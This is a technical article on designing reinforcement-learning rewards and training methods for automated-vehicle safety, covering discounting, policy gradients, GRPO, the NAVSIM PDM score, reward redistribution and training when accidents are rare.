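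Unlike the running-value reward, the equation needs no added memory. This works when each action has a predictable result, because the action that gives the best future margin is then optimal regardless of what happened before. With random traffic, the two methods can disagree. Suppose the present margin is 10 metres and the smallest later margin is equally likely to be 0 or 20 metres. The smallest margin of the whole drive is then 0 or 10 metres, which averages 5. If the algorithm averages the future first, it gets 10 metres, and the minimum of that and the present margin is also 10. Rao and colleagues guard against unlucky outcomes by always assuming the worst possible disturbance. This is cautious, but it gives a worst case instead of an average over drives.

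Maximising only the smallest margin gives a car no incentive to go anywhere. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends the approach to reaching a goal while avoiding failures. Rao and colleagues go further by combining the safety value with an ordinary task reward in one value function. They report almost no safety violations in tests of the trained policies on simulated control tasks.

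### How discounting distorts the result

These rewards add up to the metric only if γ is 1. With γ at 0.99 and steps of a tenth of a second, a crash ten seconds away counts 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, times as much as a crash now. The learner can then raise its return by postponing crashes, even if it has more of them. Suppose policy A crashes in 10% of drives, always after 5 seconds, and policy B crashes in 20% of drives, always after 20 seconds. A has an expected return of about −0.061 and B of about −0.027, so training would push the policy toward B even though B crashes twice as often.

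With a discount factor of 0.99, the return exactly equals minus the probability of crashing before the drive stops, if every drive has a 1% chance of stopping at each step instead of a fixed length. Such drives would last about ten seconds on average, so a designer who uses 0.99 for a one-minute scenario is mostly training for the next ten seconds. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses discounting to favor early arrival, by giving a reward only when the system first reaches a safe region. For collisions, discounting penalizes a late crash less than an early one.

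If scenarios have a fixed length, the designer can set γ to 1. If the algorithm needs a value below 1, how close to 1 it must be depends on the length of the drive. Over 600 steps, a γ of 0.999 reduces the final penalty to 55% of its size, while 0.9999 reduces it only to 94%. The designer could also enlarge late penalties to cancel the discount, but with γ at 0.99, a crash at step 600 would need a penalty over 400 times as large as one at the first step, which would make the value function very hard to learn.

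Discounting distorts running-value rewards in the same way. For the gaps of 30, 8 and 25 metres, the discounted rewards add up to 30 − 0.99 × 22, or 8.22 instead of 8. The discounted safety equation also gives 8.22 for this drive if the margin is the gap itself. An error of 22 centimetres is harmless, but the error grows when the danger comes later. If the margin stays at 30 metres until a collision ten seconds from now, when it becomes −1, the equation gives a value of 18.7 with γ at 0.99, although a positive value is supposed to mean that the car can stay safe. With γ at 0.9999, the value is correctly negative, at −0.7.

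The error always makes the car look safer than it is, because the equation mixes the smallest margin with larger ones from earlier in the drive. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some recent discounted formulations for changing what the value means to obtain a contraction. It proposes a discounted equation that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and its numerical results closely match the exact solutions.

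### When crashing pays

Ending the episode at a collision keeps AM exact, but it also removes every later reward, including penalties. Suppose the car receives a penalty of 1 at each step for some other reason, such as being late, and a penalty of 50 for a crash. With 100 steps left, the total penalty is 100 for finishing the drive and 50 for crashing at once, so the best policy is to accelerate into the leader. Discounting with γ = 0.99 only reduces the penalty for finishing to about 63, which is still more than 50.

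The effective penalty for a crash is therefore the crash penalty plus whatever reward the car would have collected in the rest of the drive. With a crash penalty of 50, a reward of −1 per step and 100 steps left, the effective penalty is 50 − 100 = −50, so the car gains 50 by crashing. With a reward of 1 per step, the effective penalty is 150 when 100 steps are left and 60 when 10 are left. The car then avoids crashing, but late crashes carry a smaller effective penalty than early ones, a distinction that AM does not make.

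A very large crash penalty hides the problem. Jurj and colleagues used a penalty of 3,000, which is large compared with their other terms. For example, they penalised their time-headway car at each step by a thousandth of its deviation from a two-second headway. The formula treats a standing car as moving at 0.1 metres per second, so a car standing 50 metres behind the leader has a headway of 500 seconds and a penalty of about 0.5 per step. It would have to stand there for about 6,000 steps before its total penalty exceeded the penalty for a crash.

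A designer can also remove the distortion. When the car crashes, the simulator can add the crash penalty and all the remaining step penalties at once, so that the total penalty in the example is 150 for crashing and 100 for finishing. Alternatively, the simulator can continue the episode after the crash, with the car stationary and the step penalties still accumulating. Either way, crashing is exactly 50 worse than finishing, whenever the crash happens. The size of that difference is a separate choice about how heavily to weigh an accident.

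### Correct rewards that come late and seldom

An exact reward leaves credit assignment as difficult as before. The first-collision reward arrives only at the crash, even if the mistake came sixty steps earlier, and a near miss still incurs no penalty.

The rewards also become rarer as the policy improves. If the car crashes in one of every thousand one-minute drives, the simulator computes nearly 600,000 steps for each non-zero reward. Closest distance gives non-zero rewards more often, but only when the car sets a new minimum. If the car passes something at 3 metres in the first ten seconds, every later reward is 0 unless it comes closer than that, so the reward does not encourage it to keep a larger distance for the rest of the minute.

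Nägele and colleagues found that episode length matters. In a task of simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, with 20-step episodes, training on the best result so far took about half as many steps as training on the ordinary sum of rewards. In similar tasks with many hundreds of steps per episode, learning was slow at first. They suspect that the untrained policy mostly made things worse and so received zero reward for almost the whole episode. They suggest starting with short episodes and lengthening them during training. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that estimating the safety equation's values well also takes many samples.

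An exact reward also doesn't guarantee good results in new situations. Nägele and colleagues trained a program to invest in shares, using the exact Sharpe ratio (average gain divided by the variability of gains) instead of the usual step-by-step approximation. On the years used for training, the exact reward raised the average ratio from 10.5 to 13.3. On later, unseen years, the two rewards produced average ratios of 0.51 and 0.53, with no significant difference. A driving policy could overfit a small set of training scenarios in the same way, even if its reward is exactly the metric engineers will use to judge it.

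## Training on one score per scenario

A learning algorithm can use a scenario-level metric without any step rewards. Once the simulator has scored some drives, the algorithm makes the actions of high-scoring drives more likely and those of low-scoring drives less likely. This works with any metric the simulator can compute from a finished drive, including a quantile of TTC, which is awkward to split into step rewards.

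### The policy gradient

The basic method is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Let τ be a drive, R(τ) its score, and θ the adjustable numbers inside the policy, usually the weights of a neural network. The aim is to raise J(θ), the expected score. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique*, give the estimate of its gradient as

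∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ)

The outer sum runs over N drives and the inner sum over the steps of each drive. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which θ must change to make the action at step t more likely. The algorithm moves θ a little in the combined direction, collects N new drives with the changed policy, and repeats. Karunakaran and colleagues use the formula to train a program that searches for dangerous pedestrian crossings, so their score rises with danger, and a designer training a driver reverses its sign.

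The formula works because the probability of a drive is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of how the traffic responds. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on θ, so the algorithm needs no model of the traffic. The score also doesn't have to be a sum over steps or depend only on the current state. The gradient is correct even if the policy doesn't remember useful information, such as the smallest distance so far, though such a policy may drive worse than one that does.

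The drawback is that R(τ) is the same at every step. In the earlier example, the car accelerated at step 540, braked from step 570, and crashed at step 600. If the score is −AM, all 600 actions receive −1, so the update makes the braking less likely as well as the acceleration. A common refinement credits each action only with the rewards that come after it, but this changes nothing here because the only reward comes at the end.

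Over many drives, the penalties for actions that didn't affect the outcome average out. Suppose a crash is already unavoidable at step 570. Drives in which the car then brakes and drives in which it coasts both score −1, so their effects on the policy cancel on average. At step 540 the effects don't cancel, because drives in which the car accelerates crash more often than drives in which it holds its speed. The policy therefore learns not to accelerate at step 540, but learns nothing about braking once a crash is certain. Braking would still reduce the speed of impact, but AM doesn't measure that, so a designer who cares about it needs a different score.

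### Baselines and long drives

A baseline is a number b that the algorithm subtracts from the score, replacing R(τ) with R(τ) − b. If b doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's actions, and so does b ∇ log π.

Subtracting a baseline can greatly reduce the noise, however. Suppose scores average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without a baseline, training makes the actions in even the worst drives more likely, only slightly less than those in the best drives. The variance of the gradient estimate is roughly proportional to the average squared factor, which is 0.82 without a baseline and 0.01 with a baseline of 0.9. With −AM and a crash rate of 3%, most scores are already 0, so a baseline lowers the average square only from 0.03 to 0.029. If a safe drive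 instead scores 1 and a crash scores 0, a baseline lowers it from 0.97 to 0.029.

The baseline can also depend on the state. The usual choice is the value function, which for −AM is minus the probability of a crash. At step 570 the crash is unavoidable, so the value and the score are both −1, and the braking now receives 0. At step 540 the value might be −0.1, so the acceleration receives −0.9. But harmless actions at steps 530 to 539 also receive about −0.9, since the crash came after them too.

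Longer drives make the estimate noisier. As a rough derivation, treat ∇ log π at each step as a random number with mean zero and variance σ². These numbers are uncorrelated, because each one averages zero whatever happened before it, so their sum over T steps has variance Tσ². If the score depends only weakly on any one action, the variance of the estimate from one drive is about

Tσ² · average of (R − b)²

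A 600-step drive therefore gives about ten times the variance of a 60-step drive with the same spread of scores. The effect of the one bad acceleration is no larger, so the algorithm needs about ten times as many drives to detect it. Each drive is also ten times as long, so the algorithm needs about a hundred times as many simulated steps.

Late rewards can also slow down learning a value function one step at a time. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the delay. The simplest remedy for both problems is to make fewer decisions. If the policy chooses an acceleration once a second and holds it, a one-minute drive has 60 decisions instead of 600, although the car then reacts more slowly.

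### Comparing drives from one start

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) obtains its baseline without a value function. DeepSeek introduced it to train a language model in mathematics, and according to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the aim was to reduce the cost of training.

1. The simulator starts from one scene, and the current policy produces a group of G trajectories from it. They differ because the policy chooses its actions at random.
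2. The simulator scores each finished trajectory, which gives R₁ to R_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation.
5. It gives every decision in a trajectory the resulting number, called the advantage, and updates the policy.

The advantage of trajectory i is therefore

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

For example, if four trajectories score 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are −1.6, 0, 0.53 and 1.07. A simulator suits this method because it can return to exactly the same scene as often as needed. Since all four trajectories start from that scene, a difficult junction does not make them look worse than trajectories on an empty road.

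The update also limits how far the policy can move at once. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), on training a language model to play Go, gives the full objective. The objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and ignores any gain from moving that ratio beyond a limit. With a limit of 20%, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't increase the objective further until the algorithm collects new trajectories. Another term penalises the policy for moving far from a reference policy, usually the policy at the start of this stage of training.

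GRPO does not solve credit assignment. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that when an output gets one score at the end, every part of it receives the same advantage. Good braking before a crash is therefore still penalized along with the rest of the driving.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In driving, it can give trivial differences as much weight as serious ones. A group with scores of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 might contain a crash, while a group with 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 might differ only in how smoothly the car braked. Both groups have the same advantages, −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A designer can avoid this by leaving out the division. If the score is AM alone, every trajectory in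 a group without crashes has an advantage of zero.

### The PDM score

Many recent driving planners use, as their test and often as their reward, the PDM score. It comes from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, a benchmark made from recordings of real traffic. The name refers to the Predictive Driver Model, an earlier planner that used the same scoring function to choose between possible trajectories. The planner under test receives camera images and the car's own speed and acceleration, and plans the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along this plan in steps of a tenth of a second, while everyone else moves as in the recording. The score is

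PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone.
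- TTC here is a yes-or-no term. It is 0 if the time to collision falls below a threshold at any step, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) compares acceleration and jerk with fixed limits.

NC is close to 1 − AM, except that it ignores accidents for which the car is not at fault, and the TTC term is a threshold on the lowest TTC of the drive. Both are scenario-level metrics. Because the terms are multiplied, the total score is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user, no matter how far or how smoothly the car drove.

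A safe plan with progress of 0.8 and full marks otherwise scores 11/12, or 0.917. If its TTC falls below the threshold, it scores 0.5. A policy that maximises the average score can trade safety for progress. A bolder plan that makes full progress but collides with probability q has an expected score of 1 − q, which is higher than the safe plan's score if q is below 8.3%. If the bolder plan risks only a low TTC, its expected score is higher as long as the probability of a low TTC is below 20%.

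*SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula for the extended score in the second version of NAVSIM. The extended score adds multipliers for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and it adds lane keeping and another comfort term to the weighted average.

### Putting safety before progress

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner with a reward that makes that trade much less attractive. It starts with Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, and trains it to imitate human driving on NAVSIM. The model uses the front camera image, the car's own state and its recent path to predict eight future positions and headings, half a second apart.

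Before any reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues collect this model's trajectories that collide or leave the road. For each, they search a bank of human trajectories for a similar one that is safe in the same scene. They then train the model to describe what went wrong and produce the corrected trajectory. The description comes from the simulator's records of when the failure happened and which object was involved. On the road, the model predicts its trajectory directly, without this information.

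The next stage is GRPO with a three-part reward. The feasibility test F is 1 if NC, DAC and TTC are all 1, and 0 otherwise. A trajectory that avoids a crash but falls below the TTC threshold therefore counts as unsafe.

The continuous safety score S distinguishes between trajectories that F treats alike. It uses three factors: distance to obstacles, TTC, and distance from the edge of the drivable area. For each factor, the simulator finds the smallest margin during the four seconds, which is negative if the car broke the limit, and the time of the first violation. It rescales both to lie between 0 and 1, with a time of 1 if no violation occurred. With m̄ for the rescaled margin and t̄ for the rescaled time,

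S = Σ wₖ · [(1 − ρₖ) · m̄ₖ + ρₖ · t̄ₖ]

The weights wₖ add up to 1, and ρₖ sets how much the time counts relative to the margin. Suppose clearances from −1 to 3 metres map to the range from 0 to 1, and ρ is 0.5. A car that overlaps another by a metre, first touching it after one second, gets 0.125 for this factor. A car that overlaps by 20 centimetres, first touching after 3.5 seconds, gets 0.54. The PDM score would be 0 for both if the car was at fault, so GRPO could not use it to favour the car that came closer to avoiding the collision.

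The full reward adds progress P, which is the EP term of the PDM score:

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) · S + 0.25 · F · P

An unsafe trajectory scores S, which is at most 1. A safe one scores 2 + 0.5·S + 0.25·P, which is between 2 and 2.75. Every safe trajectory therefore scores higher than every unsafe one, and progress (P) raises the score only if the trajectory is safe.

This strict order holds between single trajectories but not between policies, since training maximises an average. For example, a safe plan with S at 0.8 and progress at 0.8 earns 2.6. A riskier plan with full progress earns 2.65 when it is safe and, say, 0.5 when it isn't. The riskier plan has the higher average if it is unsafe less than 2.3% of the time. Under the PDM score, the limits were 8.3% for a collision and 20% for a low TTC. The reward in RefineDrive is several times stricter, but it can still favour a plan that makes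 more progress and is occasionally unsafe.

Sun and colleagues measure how much this matters through ablations, leaving out or replacing one part of the method at a time. All numbers are percentages on the NAVSIM test set.

| Training | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Imitation, then GRPO on the layered reward | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
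| Imitation and corrections | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Imitation and corrections, then GRPO on the PDM score | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Imitation and corrections, then GRPO on the layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Training directly on the PDM score raised that score by 2.5 points, but it also caused more collisions and more trajectories with a low TTC. The score's formula allows gains in progress to offset these losses in safety. With the layered reward, progress rose by the same amount and the collision and TTC terms did not change, so the safety gain from reinforcement learning came entirely from staying on the road.

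The layered reward also failed to protect safety on its own. Without the corrections, NC fell from 98.6 to 97.8 and TTC from 95.4 to 94.1, although every unsafe trajectory still earned less than every safe one. Sun and colleagues say the safety benefit comes partly from the correction stage, which somewhat reduces progress, and these numbers support them. Using human trajectories from the same scene for the corrections gave almost the same final PDM score, 91.6, even though safety was lower (NC 98.1, TTC 94.7) and progress was higher (EP 89.0).

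The differences are small enough that repeated training runs are needed to confirm them, and Sun and colleagues report none. When Dauner and colleagues trained another planner three times with different random seeds, its PDM score had a standard deviation of 0.56, close to the 0.6 by which the layered reward beat the plain PDM score. On a test set of about 12,000 scenes, the half-point difference in NC corresponds to roughly 60 collisions with other road users.

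Readers also cannot calculate the last column from the others. Putting RefineDrive's average terms into the formula gives 90.1 instead of 91.7, because different kinds of failures often occur in the same scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against this calculation because the evaluator applies the formula to each scene before averaging.

### Other planners and their scores

The comparison in *RefineDrive* includes other planners that use reinforcement learning after imitation. AutoVLA outputs driving actions as tokens, as a language model does, and ReCogDrive combines a vision-language model with a planner that turns random noise into a trajectory step by step. Sun and colleagues list ReCogDrive at 90.8 and AutoVLA at 89.1 on the PDM score. AutoVLA causes fewer collisions (an NC of 98.4 against 97.9) and has a low TTC less often (a TTC score of 98.0 against 94.9). ReCogDrive has the higher total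 because it stays on the road more often (a DAC of 97.3 against 95.6) and makes more progress (an EP of 87.3 against 81.9). The two planners differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what the reward did, but a designer concerned mainly with collisions might prefer AutoVLA despite its lower score.

A planner can also learn from trajectory scores without a policy gradient. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, learned to predict each term of the PDM score for many candidate trajectories. It then chose a candidate by combining these predictions with a measure of how humanlike the trajectory looked. It scored 91.3 on the public leaderboard, against 83.9 for TransFuser, the imitation planner it extended. This works because the simulator can score any candidate in a recorded scene, including ones nobody drove, so the planner learns from good and bad trajectories without driving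 them.

*DriveDPO* (2025) uses a form of direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of trajectories where one is preferred to the other. The method does not use the size of the difference, so it avoids having to set an arbitrary penalty for a crash. But a pair in which one trajectory crashes can then count the same as a pair in which one takes a slightly uncomfortable turn, much as can happen in GRPO.

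### One plan or many decisions

In NAVSIM, the planner makes its whole four-second plan before the car moves, so the plan is in effect a single action and the PDM score is its reward. This removes the mismatch between step rewards and scenario-level metrics within those four seconds, because no later decision can affect the score and there is no need to determine which of the 40 simulator steps caused a bad result. RefineDrive produces its plan as a sequence of tokens, each with the same advantage, but it chooses all of them before any traffic can respond.

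Dauner and colleagues query the planner only once per scenario, so errors cannot build up over several plans as they can in a real car, which replans long before the old plan ends. The recorded drivers also don't react to the car as real drivers would, so none slows down to let it merge. Some rear-end collisions are excluded from NC (no at-fault collisions) because a recorded vehicle behind the car cannot brake for it. A policy trained on this score therefore has little incentive to account for traffic behind it, and may brake harder than it should.

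The score also leaves out what happens after the four-second limit. Suppose a plan ends with the car travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind a stationary queue. No collision has happened, and the TTC of 2 seconds may be above the threshold. But the car needs to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared to stop in time, and the score gives no credit for slowing down earlier.

Dauner and colleagues tested how well the PDM score agrees with simulations in which the planner keeps making new plans. They ran 151 simple rule-based and learned planners on 396 scenarios. The PDM score agreed with these 15-second simulations better than the usual measure of distance from the human trajectory did. The agreement improved when they shortened the simulations to four seconds or lengthened the plans being scored, which suggests that consequences beyond the planning horizon account for part of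 the disagreement. Making the other vehicles react to the planner had little effect, though they reacted only by a simple car-following rule.

A policy that chooses an acceleration every tenth of a second, or a planner that keeps replanning, makes many decisions in each scenario, so it is again hard to tell which ones caused the score. Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, has 220 routes on which the policy must keep responding to traffic. Its success rate counts a drive as a success only if the car reaches its destination in time without a violation. A designer who trained on that result would have only one number for all the decisions on a route.

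### Spreading the score over the steps

Return redistribution uses finished drives to learn a reward for each step. A model learns to predict the final score from what happened during the drive, and the algorithm rewards each step according to how much it contributed to the predicted score.

In RUDDER, the model is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory. It predicts the final score at every step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

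rₜ = g(steps up to t) − g(steps up to t − 1)

This resembles the exact reward for a running minimum, except that it uses the change in the predicted final score instead of the change in the score so far. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that if the score is success or failure, the ideal reward is the change in the probability of success.

For the crash in the earlier example, a good model might predict a 2% chance of an accident at the start, 60% after the acceleration at step 540, and 100% by step 570. With −AM as the score, the first step receives −0.02, the acceleration receives −0.58, and the steps between it and the braking share −0.40. The braking from step 570 receives 0, because the crash was already certain. The total is −1. If the car had avoided the crash, the acceleration would still receive −0.58, and the braking that prevented the crash would receive up to +0.60. The total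 would then be 0, as AM requires, but the policy would still learn from the near miss.

The predictions are never perfect, so RUDDER adds a correction. If a drive scores −1 for a crash but its step rewards add up to −0.9, the missing −0.1 goes to an extra step at the end, or is split equally among all the steps. Every drive then keeps its original total. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use this to prove that, with a discount factor of 1, the best policies for the new rewards are also best for the original score, even if the model is poor. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a policy, and a poor model can still slow training by rewarding irrelevant steps.

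Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on small artificial problems and 52 Atari games. On the artificial problems, it learned much faster than the standard methods, and its advantage grew with the delay. The Atari results were less clear. RUDDER learned faster than the same algorithm without redistribution in 32 games and more slowly in 20, and its final score was higher in 29 games and lower in 23. It helped most in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences. They split the games into chunks of 500 frames, slightly fewer than the 600 steps of a one-minute drive.

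Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, use a simpler model. It assigns a reward r̂ to each state and action, and training adjusts r̂ until the rewards of a drive add up to its score. To save computation, each update looks at only K of the T steps, chosen at random, and scales up their sum. The error to minimise is

(R(τ) − (T/K) · Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))², summed over the K chosen steps

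Ren and colleagues prove that this error, averaged over the random choices of steps, is never smaller than the error computed from all the steps. The difference shrinks as K grows and vanishes when K equals T. A low error therefore guarantees that the learned rewards nearly add up to the score on the training drives. But the method does not correct for any remaining gap between that sum and the score, so the policy that is best for r̂ may not be best for the score. If K is 1 and all drives have the same length, the best r̂ for a state and action is the average score of the drives that contain it, divided by T.

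The method assumes that the score is roughly a sum over steps. AM satisfies this if the drive ends at the first collision, but a model that used all the steps could then fit the score perfectly with the first-collision reward, which needs no learning and is almost always zero. Choosing steps at random helps because a sample of K = 64 steps out of 600 misses the collision about nine times in ten, so the model has to predict the crash from the other steps. It will learn to penalise states that often lead to crashes, such as a small gap that is closing fast. Hard braking often comes before a crash too, and a model that cannot separate the braking from the danger that prompted it will penalise both.

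Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, with up to 1,000 steps per episode and 30 runs per task. It generally learned faster than RUDDER and reached better policies. However, they calculated the episode score by adding up the step rewards, so the method's assumption that the score is a sum was guaranteed to hold. The lowest TTC of a drive would be a harder test because it is a minimum rather than a sum.

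Neither study tested an automated vehicle in traffic, so their results show only that the idea can work when rewards come late. Later methods divide the score differently. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) again uses simulated robots and a lunar lander, and examines how much rewards at neighbouring steps depend on each other. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward to the events that explain an outcome, however much earlier they happened, and keeps the total unchanged. To use any of these methods with AM, a designer needs both crashes and safe drives in the training data, because a model trained only on safe drives would not learn to predict crashes.

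## Training when accidents are rare

As a policy trained on an accident score improves, it has fewer and fewer accidents to learn from. In GRPO with AM as the whole score, a group of trajectories without a crash does not change the policy, because every trajectory scores the same. The probability that none of a group's eight trajectories crashes is 43% (0.9⁸) when one scenario in ten ends in an accident, and 99.2% (0.999⁸) when one in a thousand does.

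| Accident rate | Groups of eight with identical scores | Scenarios simulated per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 43% | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | about 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.2% | about 1,000 |

In half of the wasted groups in the first row, all eight trajectories crash. GRPO learns as little from a scene where the car always crashes as from one where it never does. Larger groups don't help much, because at one accident per thousand scenarios, a group needs about 700 trajectories for an even chance of containing an accident.

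The table applies when every scene is equally dangerous. Suppose instead that 1% of scenes are dangerous, and that the car crashes one time in ten in those scenes and never in the rest. The overall crash rate is still one in a thousand, but 57% of the groups that start in a dangerous scene are useful. Most of the computing time goes to the other scenes, where the car has nothing to learn about accidents.

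In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) describe the same problem for deep learning in general. They define the rarity r of critical events so that one in 10ʳ training samples is critical. They assume that the gradients of the other samples cancel out on average and are about as large as those of critical samples, though they expect the assumption about size to hold mainly at the start of training, when the network's weights are still random. Under these assumptions, they prove that the usual gradient estimate has at least 10ʳ times the variance of an estimate that uses only the critical samples. If one sample in a thousand is critical, the variance is at least 1,000 times as large. They say the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but this is because r is a logarithm, and halving the share of critical samples only doubles the factor of 10ʳ.

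### Keeping the steps that could change the outcome

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, remove the steps at which the choice of action makes no difference. They call a state s uncritical if

q(s, a) = v(s) for every action a,

where v(s) is the value of the state and q(s, a) is the expected score after taking action a there. With AM as the score, an empty road is uncritical, and so is any state in which a crash is already certain. In the earlier drive that ended in a crash at step 600, perhaps only steps 530 to 570 were critical. Dropping the others leaves the expected gradient unchanged, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does.

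The method works as follows:

1. The simulator plays an episode as usual.
2. A safety metric marks the states that may be critical.
3. The algorithm drops all other states, and drops the whole episode if it has no critical state.
4. It connects each remaining state to the next remaining one, so that the final reward passes back along a much shorter chain.
5. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy from what is left.

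The fourth step matters when the causes of a crash are far apart in time. In one accident that Feng and colleagues generated, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and the car crashed. The 28 time steps between the two manoeuvres were uncritical. An algorithm that learns values step by step would have to pass the result back through 28 value estimates that are mostly noise.

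Feng and colleagues developed the method to train test traffic, and the car under test does not learn. In their first experiment, a program controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and received 20 points if the car crashed and 0 otherwise. The filter removed 80.5% of the episodes and 99.3% of the steps. The program learned from the remaining data how to cause crashes, while the same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

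Feng and colleagues then trained the surrounding traffic so that testers could measure a car's crash rate in fewer tests. On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million tests of 400 metres each with ordinary traffic and 91,000 with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. On two test tracks, where a real car drove among simulated vehicles, 156 tests on one and 117 on the other each replaced more than 20 million, although the models of ordinary traffic used there were simplified. These speed-ups, from about a thousand to a hundred thousand times, are for testing a finished car and don't measure how fast a car can learn to drive.

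Training a driver this way requires a different filter. Feng and colleagues used an upper estimate of the probability of a crash within a short time, such as one second, to mark states. In the earlier example, the car made its mistake six seconds before the crash, so a filter that covers only the next second might drop the decision that caused it. Feng and colleagues say that other safety metrics can replace theirs as long as the marked states include all the critical ones. A designer training a driver should therefore use a metric that covers a longer period, and accept that the filter will keep some unnecessary steps.

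The benefit of filtering out safe drives also depends on the learning algorithm. In plain REINFORCE with −AM as the score, a safe drive adds zero to the gradient, so removing it changes nothing. Feng and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method with a learned value function. Errors in the value function add noise even in safe drives, and the filter removes this noise.

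### Learning from near misses

Feng and colleagues left the training of cars to later work. The laboratory that shared their code released *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"* (2024), which applies dense learning to training. In 2026, a team led by the University of Michigan published a method in *Nature Communications* that trains the driving algorithm on both crashes and near misses. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the method improved the vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test track. The announcement omits what the 90% measures and which training method it was compared with, so it is weak evidence of how much training on near misses helps.

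Near misses should still help the policy learn. University of Michigan Engineering reports that they are a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated testing. AM is 0 for a near miss, but the drive still passes through states in which a different action would have led to a crash. Suppose the policy crashes half the time from such a state. With a value function as the baseline, the actions that follow receive an advantage of −0.5 if the car crashes and +0.5 if it escapes. The escape is as informative as the crash, and the algorithm needs examples of both to learn which action made the difference.

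### Training an adversary to cause accidents

A designer can also train a second program, called an adversary, to create dangerous scenarios for the car. An early example is the work of Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Collide*. Their adversary places a cyclist near the car's route by choosing four numbers: two coordinates, a direction, and how close the car must come before the cyclist starts moving. It knows the car's route and target speed. After the simulator has played the scenario, the adversary receives

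R = −(distance between car and cyclist) + 10 if they collide − 20 if the cyclist starts too close to the route.

The adversary learns from this score using REINFORCE, with an extra term to encourage variety. Ding and colleagues report that this finds dangerous scenarios more efficiently than a grid search or human design. But the car they attacked was an easy target because it ran a simple controller that follows a planned path.

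The adversary makes all four choices before the scenario starts, so it hardly has a credit assignment problem, but it still has the rarity problem. If most random placements lead to no collision, a reward for collisions alone is almost always zero, and it is the same for near misses and wide misses. The distance term solves this by rewarding near misses, so the adversary, like a driver, is trained on a proxy.

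*Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) used time to collision (TTC) as the proxy. It trained an adversary that received a reward of 1/TTC at each step and 100 for a collision with a simulated car running Apollo, Baidu's driving software. When the adversary could change the weather, it created fog so dense that Apollo could not read the traffic lights and stopped. When it controlled only the speed of one other car, it waited until Apollo was behind that car and then reversed.

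Their reward also has weaknesses common to proxies. The adversary earns as much from a hundred steps at a TTC of one second as from a collision, so it may do well by staying dangerously close without hitting the car. Cho and Behl also calculate TTC from the absolute difference in speed, so two cars moving apart get the same TTC as two approaching each other.

Feng and colleagues did not use such a proxy in their reward, but they still needed an estimate of danger to choose which steps to keep. Using the estimate in this filter is safer than using it in the reward, because a filter that marks too many states as critical slows training without changing its goal, whereas a mistake in the reward changes the goal.

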